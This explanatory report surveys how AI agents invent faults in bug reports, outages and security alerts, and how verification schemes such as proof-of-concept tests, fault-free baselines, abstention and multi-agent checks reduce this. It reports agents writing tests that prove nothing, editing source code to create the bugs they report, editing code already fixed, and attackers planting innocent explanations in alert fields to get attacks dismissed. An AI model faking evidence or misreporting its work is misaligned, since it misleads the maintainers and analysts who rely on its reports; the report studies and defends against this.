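Memory use rises and falls every five minutes. Suppose it normally ranges from 400 to 1,000 megabytes, but the software's baseline is a recent quiet stretch with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 20. A reading of 900 then scores 15. Against the full range, with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of about 173, the same reading scores 1.2. When Lee and colleagues used the whole fault-free period as the baseline, the share of windows with a false flag dropped from 97% to 4%.

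Models rely on such flags. Qwen3-4B justified its final choice by a large anomaly score in 76% of 640 attempts, yet the faulty component had the largest score in only 8% of incidents. In 68% of attempts, the model's answer did not match its own analysis of how the fault had spread.

To address this, the researchers give the model a fault-free profile, which records how often each signal looks abnormal when nothing is wrong. For example, the note on a signal might read "fires in 0.39% of normal windows". They also list the components with the rarest signals first, which put the faulty component at the top for two-thirds of the incidents. On average, about half a day of fault-free data worked nearly as well as the full history. With less than two hours of data on the banking system, many ordinary fluctuations looked rare and accuracy fell sharply.

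Lee and colleagues gave models only cases that contained a real fault, never the fault-free windows. Their study shows that healthy systems produce plenty of false leads, but it doesn't measure how often a model would follow one if it could answer that nothing was wrong.

A coding agent that finds the reported bug gone and keeps looking has a good chance of finding another one. This may have happened in FixedBench, where most of Sonnet 4.6's unneeded edits addressed a problem similar to the reported one. Most of the bugs that models found in PROBE were real, but maintainers hadn't fixed them. Paina and colleagues estimate that only 26 to 47% of a perfect bug finder's findings in the same projects would match bugs that maintainers had fixed during the study period.

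But harmless oddities in the network alone can't explain why the false-alarm rate in FaulT-Bench depended so much on the wording of the ticket, because the network and its oddities stayed the same. The wording must have affected how long the models looked or how readily they accepted what they found.

### How the explanations combine

None of the explanations fits every earlier case.

| Earlier case | Explanations that fit |
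|---|---|
| GPT-5 accepted most of the invalid HackerOne reports | Taking the reported fault for granted |
| The Volvo agent followed the reporter's theory about braking | A wrong diagnosis in the report |
| Claude blamed rising demand for the effects of a lost cache | A conspicuous but misleading signal |
| Sonnet 4.6 recognised that a bug was gone and edited the code anyway | Rewards for acting |
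| Agents disproved a network complaint and blamed a harmless condition | Assuming that something is wrong, rewards for answering, and oddities |

The strongest evidence for the role of rewards comes from the runs in which Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was already fixed and still edited the code. It no longer believed the user's report, so deference to the user doesn't explain those edits. Permission to change nothing also helped far more than extra reasoning, which again suggests that rewards play a role. But the model may have made some of those edits simply because its instructions told it to fix the bug.

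The network agents probably made their mistake in two stages. They first disproved the complaint but kept searching, either because they assumed that a complaint must have a cause or because their training had favoured finding one. They then found a harmless condition and, with no record of how common it was, named it as the cause. This explanation fits the extra false alarms that came with vague tickets and, on clear tickets, with SADE's playbooks, since both prolong the search.

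Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same healthy networks with a neutral request, such as "Check whether this network has a fault." If the false alarms disappeared, the complaint would be the cause. If they continued, the agents' training and procedures would be more likely causes. Adding fault-free profiles to half the runs would show how many of the remaining false alarms occur because an agent can't tell an ordinary oddity from a symptom.

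## Requiring a running test before a bug report is accepted

A maintainer can refuse to consider a bug report until someone supplies a proof of concept, a runnable test that triggers the reported bug and shows its effect. A model can still invent a bug, but it must then trigger that bug on a real computer. Agents often respond with a test that looks convincing but proves nothing, so someone also has to check the test.

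### Why running the code is better than asking another model

A second model that reviews a report usually has the same text and code as the first, so it can easily make the same mistake. If it runs the program, the result doesn't depend on either model's analysis.

Cambronero and colleagues measured how often reviewers at Google recognised a repair agent's wrong patches. A model that read the complete record of the agent's work and decided whether the patch fixed the bug recognised only 7% of them. A reviewer that worked from a written specification of a correct fix recognised 58%.

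Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 looked for vulnerabilities just by reading Firefox's code. The models raised too many false alarms for this to be practical. Mozilla's later system, in which agents write and run tests, found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla gives much of the credit to better models, so the improvement can't all be due to the tests.

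In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says the company's bug-hunting system filters out false alarms very reliably as long as it has a clearly defined success condition. Memory errors are easy to confirm because AddressSanitizer, which monitors a program's memory use as it runs, either reports an error or doesn't. Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives, and most of them arose because an agent had changed a precondition, for example by turning on a test-only setting.

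A test's output still needs interpreting, and models can be good at that. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a strict rule for matching crash reports accepted 50 of 106 valid tests and 2 invalid ones. A model that judged the evidence from the same runs accepted 99 valid tests and 3 invalid ones. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) warns that models often misclassify findings when asked directly which are false alarms, and likewise gives the model a log of what the program did.

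### What a valid proof of concept must show

A valid test has to show that the real program's code runs, that the claimed condition occurs, and that the claimed consequence follows.

Suppose a report claims that a program stores the length of a file in 32 bits, which can't hold a number above 4,294,967,295. A larger number wraps around, so a length of 4,294,967,301 bytes becomes

4,294,967,301 − 2^32 = 5

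If the program then reserves 5 bytes and copies the whole file into them, it overwrites other memory. A valid test gives the real program such a file and shows both the wrong length and the overwriting. The table shows how a test could fail to do this.

| Requirement | A test that doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| The real code runs | The agent writes a small program with the same mistake and attacks that instead. |
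| The claimed condition occurs | The agent removes a check that would have rejected the file for being too long. |
| The claimed consequence follows | The test prints "vulnerable" whether or not anything overwrites memory. |

Agents make all three mistakes. In *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. In 338 runs, they produced 116 tests that appeared to succeed, but only 65 of these reached the vulnerable code. One test was supposed to attack a library that unpacks archives, but the agent wrote its own unsafe unpacking code and attacked that instead. Another test printed a success message even if its own check had failed. The agents produced these empty tests even though all 20 vulnerabilities were real. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

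According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), agents sometimes edit the source code so that their attack works, then report the bug they created. Cloudflare therefore requires every test to run on the original code and treats a finding without a working test as fake. Requiring the original code would be too strict for some of Mozilla's tests, which check whether an attacker who already controls the part of Firefox that displays web pages could break into the rest. In those tests, an agent may modify that part but nothing else.

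A valid test shows that a bug is real, but the report may still explain it wrongly. Cloudflare runs the test before and after applying the proposed patch. A failure followed by a pass is some evidence for the explanation, although a patch can hide a symptom without removing its cause.

### How AnyPoC checks a report

AnyPoC, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues introduced in *ANYPoC* (2026), divides the job among several agents:

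1. The analyzer checks the report's facts against the source code and documentation. It works out what would cause the bug, what the consequence would be and what evidence would demonstrate it. If the report is wrong, it rejects it.
2. The generator writes a test and keeps revising it until it triggers the bug. It may give up if it concludes that the report is false or that a test is impossible in its environment.
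3. The generator then runs the finished test again and saves the logs. The researchers added this step because the generator sometimes stopped without having run its test properly.
4. The checker receives the report, the test and the logs, but not the generator's reasoning. It decides what signal would reveal the bug, runs the test in a fresh workspace and looks for that signal. It also judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the bug through normal use.

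In one case, according to the bug report, a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits. The checker required a real bug to trigger an error from a tool that detects undefined behaviour (operations whose results the programming language doesn't define). It ran the generator's test in several settings and rejected it because the error never appeared.

Others also separate finding a bug from confirming it. After Claude found its first Firefox bug, a researcher at Anthropic reproduced it on an independent virtual machine, and two colleagues also validated it before the company reported it. The judge in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) replays each crash on fresh machines. A model then examines the evidence without access to the test's source code or the agent's earlier work.

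AnyPoC rejected another false report before writing any test. The report claimed that Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime written in Rust, could copy zero bytes using a null pointer, and that this was undefined behaviour in Rust.

The analyzer found the call in the code, with the values the report described. It then checked Rust's documentation, where two versions of the rule disagreed, and found that the rule had changed. The report described the code's behavior correctly but mistakenly called it a bug.

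A running test might not have settled the matter, because undefined behaviour can look perfectly normal when a program runs. The analyzer had to check the rule itself. On average, the analyzer's fact-checking accounted for 72% of the false reports that AnyPoC rejected, the generator for 21% and the checker for 7%. Zhao and colleagues didn't try the false reports without the analyzer, so it's unclear how many the later steps would have caught.

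### Results on true and false reports

Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on 192 bug reports about seven large programs, including Chromium, Firefox and SQLite. Half came from an AI bug finder they had built, and half from other users of the programs' bug trackers. Each half contained 48 true reports and 48 false ones. Every agent had to supply a valid test or say that none was possible, and the researchers checked each test by hand.

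| Agent | True reports: valid test | True reports: invalid test | True reports: rejected | False reports: rejected | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 51 | 2 | 4 of 96 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 of 96 | 6 | 28 | 82 of 96 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 of 96 | 40 | 9 | 14 of 96 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 of 96 | 2 | 33 | 92 of 96 | $2.61 |

On their own, Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports and Codex failed to reject 85%. In each of these cases, the agent supplied a test that proved nothing. The two versions of AnyPoC, which used the same models, rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports. Claude Code and Codex were allowed to report that no test was possible, but this wasn't enough. Similar permission in the abstain-or-fix instruction had helped with bugs that were already fixed.

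AnyPoC wrongly rejected 28 or 33 of the 96 true reports, while the ordinary agents rejected only 2 or 9. However, about half of the ordinary agents' tests for real bugs were invalid, so AnyPoC still produced more valid tests.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports and 15 of them describe real bugs, the same share as at curl. At these rates, Codex alone would send the maintainers about 86 tests, 7 of them valid. AnyPoC with Codex would send about 13, 9 or 10 of them valid, but it would discard about 5 of the 15 real bugs.

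AnyPoC's higher cost doesn't explain its advantage. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on every report, at a cost of $4.67 per report, and it produced valid tests for 56 of the true reports. A human would have had to examine 366 tests to find the valid ones, compared with 82 for AnyPoC.

Part of the comparison was biased in AnyPoC's favour, because the researchers took the bug finder's 48 false reports from those that AnyPoC had already rejected. The reports from other users don't have this bias. AnyPoC rejected 40 of their 48 false reports with Claude Code and 47 with Codex, so its advantage there was just as clear. But it also rejected 19 and 21 of their 48 true reports, or 40% and 44%. These rates are probably a better guide to how often it would discard a real bug that somebody else had reported.

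Outside this evaluation, AnyPoC also helped three of the researchers reduce about 2,700 candidate reports to 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of these bugs and fixed 92, and they adopted 46 of the tests for their own projects.

### Choosing bugs and patches at Google

Cambronero and colleagues' policy also filters an agent's work, but it relies more on models' judgement. One model predicts whether a bug is suitable for automatic repair, and another judges the resulting patch. The aim is to save developers from reviewing patches that are unlikely to be correct.

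The first model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gets the bug's title and description but not the code. It outputs "success" or "failure", and the repair agent tries to fix the bug only if the model gives "success" a probability of at least 50%. The prompt lists signs of an easy repair, such as a report that points to the exact file.

After the agent produces a patch, automatic checks reject it if it breaks the build or existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a specification of a correct fix without access to the real fix. A second call to the same model compares the patch with the specification and gives a verdict, which the software uses to calculate a confidence score.

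The researchers tested this on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The repair agent made 20 attempts at each, and a hidden test determined whether a patch worked.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate per patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| First model | 39 | 21% |
| First model, and the judge accepts the patch | 33 | 29% |
| First model, and the score is in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
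| First model, and the score is in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

With the strictest setting, developers would see a working patch about half of the time instead of one time in nine, but would get no patches for 162 of the 174 bugs. The agent could not fix many of those bugs anyway, since it had fixed only 47 of the 174 in any attempt. But the figures imply that the first model alone set aside about 30 of those 47. Given one working patch for a bug, the strictest judge would also show that patch only 16% of the time.

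The judge also helped with bugs reported by machines. For 198 null-pointer crashes, the strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. Another 50 bugs came with tests that reproduced them. These tests were evidence that the bugs existed, but only half of the patches that passed them were acceptable.

This policy doesn't address invented bugs. All 174 bugs were real and had a known fix, and the researchers assume someone has already confirmed that each one needs a code change. The first model abstains when a bug looks too hard to repair, not when the bug doesn't exist. It might even favour some fabricated reports, because it checks for precise locations and clear steps to reproduce the bug, both of which the false HTTP/3 report to curl included.

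### What a failed reproduction means

A bug may be real even if an agent can't reproduce it. Of the 125 reports that AnyPoC rejected with Codex, 33 (26%) described real bugs. In a project where only 15 in 100 reports are true, about 6% of AnyPoC's rejections would be wrong at the same error rates. Zhao and colleagues accept that a valid test proves a report true but the lack of one doesn't prove it false.

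A test can fail to reproduce a real bug for many reasons. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, classified 435 failed attempts made with two small models. Some tests used the wrong input, checked for the wrong result or referred to a file in the wrong place. In one case, the testing tool rejected a command-line option, so the test never ran. The best combination of tool and model reproduced only 62.4% of the bugs.

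Attempts to reproduce a bug sometimes fail because of problems with the report or the test environment. *IssueLighter* (2026) cites an earlier study in which bug reports were impossible to reproduce because of missing information, ambiguous specifications or faults in third-party software. In *From Bug Reports to Browser-Executable Procedures* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce website bugs. Most failures came from trouble operating the web page, and others from missing files, data or settings.

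Some kinds of fault are especially hard to reproduce:

- **Race conditions.** In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations happens first. If a race causes a failure in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 1,000 runs all pass is 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%. An agent can sometimes improve the odds. One of Mozilla's test cases flooded Firefox with thousands of certificate hashes to prolong the moment when a race could occur.
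- **Faults in AI agents.** Some bugs appear only when a language model gives a particular response. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined 255 of them and notes that they are hard to reproduce because a model's responses vary.
- **Missing hardware or systems.** A test can't run on a machine the agent doesn't have. Cloudflare's agents can ask for what they need, and one requested a FreeBSD machine to confirm its finding.
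- **Faults seen only in production.** A clean copy of a program lacks the traffic, data and history of a live service. Agents can imitate some of this, as when one of Mozilla's test cases simulated a malicious domain name server.

A running test can't settle a dispute over whether the behaviour it shows is a flaw. The Mythos scan of curl, for example, reported limitations that were already documented. Two of the bugs that AnyPoC reported to developers turned out to be intended behaviour, although the reports led the developers to revise their documentation. A bug, like an outage, can also have more than one correct explanation. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) gives the example of two operations that interfere with each other's data. One engineer may blame a missing lock, and another may blame the order of the operations.

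How a system records a failed reproduction therefore matters. AnyPoC discards a report both when the analyzer has disproved it, as with Wasmtime, and when the generator has merely failed to write a test. Cloudflare has a separate "needs repro" category for findings that look plausible but that a person has to reproduce before anyone trusts them.

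## Confirming a fault in a live system before explaining it

A maintainer can ask for a test that triggers a bug, but an on-call engineer often can't replay an outage. The engineer, or an agent working for them, has to confirm the fault by observing the system.

Accepted practice is to confirm a fault before explaining it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, describes an order in which detection and triage establish the incident, localization narrows the candidates, and diagnosis explains the cause. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), adds that tests should rule out weaker explanations, not support a story that is merely convincing. An agent that goes straight from an alert to a cause skips establishing the incident.

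### One alert, step by step

Suppose an online shop's monitoring software pages an engineer at 03:10 with the alert "Checkout is failing". An agent could handle it in five steps:

1. Restate the alert as a measurement on a named component over a stated period. Here, the software sends the alert when more than 3% of requests to the checkout service fail within ten minutes. Between 03:00 and 03:10, 2 of 50 failed, or 4%.
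2. Confirm that the component exists and that the measuring tool works. The agent finds the checkout service among the running services and checks that the same query returns sensible numbers for another service.
3. Compare the measurement with periods when nothing was wrong.
4. Record the fault as confirmed, refuted or undetermined.
5. If the fault is confirmed, propose causes, each with an observation that would refute it.

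The third step matters a lot in this case. Suppose 0.5% of requests fail on an ordinary night, for instance because customers lose their connection. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 2 of 50 requests fail is

1 − 0.995^50 − 50 × 0.005 × 0.995^49 ≈ 2.6%

There are 36 ten-minute periods between midnight and 6 am, so a healthy checkout service would set off this alert about once a night. The alert is accurate, but it doesn't establish whether the service has a fault.

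If 19 of the 50 requests in the next ten minutes fail, the agent can record the fault as confirmed. If none fail, the fault may still be present, because a service that fails 4% of requests would get through 50 without a failure 13% of the time (0.96^50). If the agent also sends 100 test requests and they all succeed, that chance drops to 0.2%, and the agent can record the fault as refuted for that period. If the error counter stops reporting, the fault remains undetermined.

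Once the fault is confirmed, the agent might propose these causes:

| Proposed cause | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The release at 02:55 broke checkout | Servers still running the old version fail just as often |
| A surge in traffic overloaded it | Customers are sending no more requests than at the same hour yesterday |
| The payment provider is down | Requests fail before they reach the payment step |

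### Which steps have experimental support

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, but not the whole order.

Indirect evidence supports restating an alert as a definite claim about a named device. In FaulT-Bench, agents raised fewer false alarms when the ticket made such a claim. But the reporters supplied those details, so an agent that rewrites a vague ticket itself may not gain as much.

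Confirming that the component exists is reasonable practice and usually takes one query. A similar check would have shown that the function in the curl report didn't exist.

Comparison with fault-free periods has partial support. It helped Lee and colleagues rank suspect components, but only in incidents with a real fault.

The best-supported approach is to let the agent report that there is no fault. In FixedBench, the abstain-or-fix instruction greatly reduced unneeded edits but also made agents leave more broken code unfixed.

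Pairing each proposed cause with an observation that would refute it is mostly reasonable practice. DiagGuard, which makes an agent reconcile its draft diagnosis with the evidence, improved accuracy, but it doesn't require a separate test for each cause.

### Causely's test on a healthy application

In *Causely*, the company Causely tests its own product, which maps an application's services and infers root causes from their telemetry. The company ran four agents on a demonstration shop with 24 services, with and without the product. The payment service had a fault in 48 of the 72 runs, and the shop was healthy in the other 24.

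Each agent answered only three questions about the healthy shop. Without the product, two of the four agents reported incidents in two of their three answers (67%), and the other two reported none. With the product, which can return an explicit "no active root cause", the rate fell to zero for one of the agents that had reported incidents and to 33% for the other.

Across all four agents, invented incidents fell from 4 in 12 answers to 1 in 12. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 32% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the result is only suggestive. The product also gave the agents its map of the services, so the explicit negative answer may not be the only cause of the drop.

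In two of the three questions, the user claimed to see an alert about checkout errors, although the shop was healthy. The company's results by type of question imply that at least three of the four invented incidents appeared in answers to these two questions.

The paper describes three of the mistakes, and a different step would probably have exposed each one. HolmesGPT is an agent for diagnosing outages.

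| Mistake | Step that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Codex built an incident from errors left over from a restart 74 minutes earlier | Restating the claim for a stated period |
| HolmesGPT's connection test failed because a program it needed was missing, and it concluded that checkout wasn't responding | Confirming that the measuring tool works |
| HolmesGPT blamed genuine certificate errors that had nothing to do with checkout | Comparing with fault-free periods |

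Claude Code raised no false alarms on the healthy shop, but it took an average of 348 seconds per question, nearly four times as long as when the shop had a fault. The company says this is because nothing in raw telemetry shows an agent when to stop looking.

### "Indeterminate" as an answer at Azure

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes a much larger trial of explicit abstention, though without a language model. The system, CoreSec, identifies the device or cable responsible for network incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its predecessor added up weighted warning signs and selected the device or cable with the highest total. At any time, 0.3 to 1% of the links in such a network have some problem, so the old system could name a device or cable even when the network wasn't at fault. Between 18 and 22% of its answers were false.

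CoreSec uses two thresholds for each signal and treats anything between them as undecided. It also treats some signals as essential. For example, if a server's report on its own connection is missing or out of date, CoreSec won't identify the cable as the cause, even if the other signals strongly suggest it. It classifies each component as healthy, unhealthy or indeterminate, and it reports no cause if the evidence is insufficient for all of them.

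CoreSec's rate of false answers fell below 1% over three years and more than 700,000 incidents. The share of incidents in which it abstained fell from 10% to 1.5% as engineers added sources of telemetry. Missing telemetry accounts for about 60% of the abstentions and conflicting signals for about 39%. When CoreSec abstains, it suspends automatic repairs and gives an engineer a list of the missing signals and the components that partial evidence implicates.

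The accuracy figure is less certain than the number of incidents suggests, because the ground truth comes from postmortems written by people who could see CoreSec's answer. They corrected it only about once a quarter, which may have been because it was usually right or because they were reluctant to overrule it. But repairs triggered by mistake also fell by 80%, a figure that doesn't depend on the postmortems.

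### Amazon's triage agent for Kiro

Amazon uses a language model for similar work and leaves the decision to a human. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. The agent has to establish whether an alarm is real, what broke and who is affected. A dip in availability might mean a capacity shortage, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly set alarm.

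Each investigation has five stages: orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's answers were stalling midway. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the agent reported that the stalls were affecting customers and that it had ruled out every explanation except a production bug and capacity scaling. It left both open for the engineer to decide.

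Each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check it. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In another investigation, an alarm looked like a capacity shortage across an entire model. The agent matched each error to the servers that handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. A shortage across the whole model would have affected more groups.

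For ambiguous decisions, the agent consults models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. Their agreement is less informative, since Mehta found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could misread a bug in the same way.

The agent also stores engineers' corrections and reuses them in later sessions. That process once accepted whatever text was pending. CoreSec had a related problem. Some of its inputs were health summaries that other teams had derived partly from its earlier answers, so once it had attributed a failure to a switch, it was more likely to attribute later failures to the same switch. In some cases this hid unrelated failures for hours. The engineers removed those inputs. An agent that compares an alert with past incidents should therefore use the original measurements rather than earlier diagnoses where it can.

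Somarouthu works on the product that runs the agent, and the 13 minutes measure its speed, not how often it is right.

### Choosing a cause from supplied evidence

A model can't make up a log entry if it can only choose from entries that ordinary software has collected. Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* with Jev, a model that answers questions by picking from a list of options. They tested it on SREGym, a benchmark by Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) that injects faults into live systems.

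A program collects events, logs and resource usage from the system and summarises them for each component. Jev picks the component most likely to be at fault. The program then gathers more detail about that component and numbers each piece of evidence. Jev classifies the component as the origin of the failure, affected by it or unrelated, and selects the evidence that best supports its answer. If the component was affected by the failure but did not start it, the program follows its dependencies to another candidate.

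In one test, a web server kept running out of memory. Its template allowed 256 mebibytes, but new copies got only 16. The program found this difference and a rule that could rewrite the limit whenever a new copy started. Jev classified the server as the origin and selected the item that contained both. The program then named the rule as the cause.

The pipeline attempted 21 faults five times each, and 80 of its 105 diagnoses passed. Its median time was 14.6 seconds, and Jev cost about 15 cents for all 105. But the pipeline never abstained, so the engineer got a wrong or inadequate answer the other 25 times. All 25 failures came from five faults that it got wrong or answered inadequately on every attempt, so repeating the diagnosis wouldn't have exposed the mistakes.

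Requiring the model to choose from real evidence stops it from fabricating evidence but not from drawing a wrong inference. The approach also depends on the program collecting the decisive fact, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the program did much of the diagnostic work in the memory case. Every test contained a fault, so the results don't show whether Jev would classify every component of a healthy system as unrelated.

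### How the base rate affects trust in a diagnosis

An engineer who receives a diagnosis wants to know how likely it is that the fault exists. The agent's error rates aren't enough to answer this, because it also depends on how many of the incoming alerts are false. If *b* is the share of alerts that are false, *f* the over-diagnosis rate and *d* the share of real faults the agent detects, then

share of reported faults that are invented = b × f / (b × f + (1 − b) × d)

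Suppose an agent detects 95% of real faults and wrongly diagnoses a fault in 17% of healthy networks, the average rate for standard tickets in FaulT-Bench. The table shows the results for 1,000 alerts.

| | 40% of alerts are false | 90% of alerts are false |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults reported | 570 of 600 | 95 of 100 |
| Invented faults reported | 68 of 400 | 153 of 900 |
| Share of reported faults that are invented | 11% | 62% |

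The same agent's reports are mostly right in the first company and mostly wrong in the second. Detecting more real faults would barely help. Even if the agent found all of them, 60% of its reports in the second company would still be invented. To bring that share down to 10%, it would have to report a fault for no more than about 1.2% of false alerts.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Requiring two independent checks with these error rates to both find a fault would reduce the invented share in the second company from 62% to 22%, but the agent would miss about 10% of real faults instead of 5%. Two checks by the same model on the same evidence are unlikely to be independent.

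### Security alerts, where most alarms are false

Companies with large networks use software that sends an alert whenever activity resembles an attack. An analyst then closes the alert or passes it on for deeper investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins.

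*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent from Amazon Web Services, the researchers' employer, handles alerts caused by attacks and by harmless activity. The researchers imitated real incidents in test accounts and created harmless cases that look suspicious, such as an administrator's legitimate work. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (3%) and reported an attack in 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). The paper's separate false-alarm rates for four types of attack imply about 100 false alarms, so 27% may be slightly too low. The researchers estimate that human analysts miss 10 to 15% of attacks and raise false alarms in 20 to 30% of harmless cases.

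In this test, 16% of the attacks the agent reported were harmless activity. If 90% of alerts were harmless, that share would rise to 71% at the same error rates.

Tsegai and colleagues found agents making the opposite mistake, dismissing real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding records before closing or escalating an alert. The researchers tried five ways of organising the investigation, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best dismissed 91 of the attack alerts (40%), though its scores imply only one false alarm. The worst dismissed 70%.

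The agents often treated an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. With one common design, an agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, so in the order of work above, the agent should treat the fault as undetermined rather than refuted.

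Reviewing their own decisions made the agents less accurate. One design corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into mistakes, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132.

Their different tasks may explain why the security agents dismissed too much while the network agents diagnosed too much. The security agents had to choose between closing and escalating an alert, so closing it was a normal result. Many of the harmless alerts were routine, such as successful logins to a mail server. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is uncertain.

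### Requiring more evidence before a dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and commits to a decision. A second agent challenges that decision without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third either decides or requests more evidence. A search that returns nothing counts as a gap in the evidence unless it supports a harmless explanation.

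AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3%) and raised 12 false alarms. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with about 2 cents for the cheapest earlier design.

Most of the improvement may come from the first agent. On a smaller set with 54 attacks, it alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents reduced the false alarms from five to one. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved its results.

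A second recording shows the effect of the base rate. Only 6% of its 337 alerts came from attacks, compared with 18% in the first. AIDA's false-alarm rate on harmless alerts fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the share of its escalations that were false rose from 5% to about 10%. That 10% is only 2 of 21 escalations.

### Delay and dismissed faults

CoreSec may wait up to 16 minutes for telemetry before it settles on an answer. Engineers told Gaikwad and Pandey that a confident wrong answer costs them 20 minutes to disprove. If better checks reduce wrong answers from 20% to 1%, they save an average of

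(0.20 − 0.01) × 20 = 3.8 minutes per incident

It makes sense to hold back the explanation and any risky repair until the fault is confirmed, but not a step that is easy to reverse. Making everyone wait 16 minutes to save about four would not be worthwhile, but CoreSec recomputes its answer every five minutes, so an engineer can use early results. The engineer can also restore the service first, as Google advises. Comparing only the minutes leaves out the harm from a wrong repair.

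Dismissing a real fault can be worse than a delay, because nobody may look at it again. This mistake is hard to notice when real faults are rare. Suppose 1% of security alerts come from attacks, and an agent dismisses 40% of those alerts and nearly all the harmless ones. About 99.6% of its dismissals would still be correct.

One safeguard is to limit which alerts a model may close. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this in a simulation of a large company's systems. Without such limits, the models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31 to 44% of the attacks they saw. Attackers could get more attacks dismissed by writing innocent explanations into fields the model read.

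Canale then used a fixed rule to send the highest-risk alerts directly to analysts and let Gemini 4 close other alerts only when its stated confidence was at least 90%. In three simulated companies, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks.

Sending every undetermined case to a person is safer, but it gives people more to investigate. CoreSec's current abstention rate of 1.5% leaves them about ten incidents a day across more than 60 Azure regions. At the same rate, a security team with 20,000 alerts a day would have 300 left to investigate.
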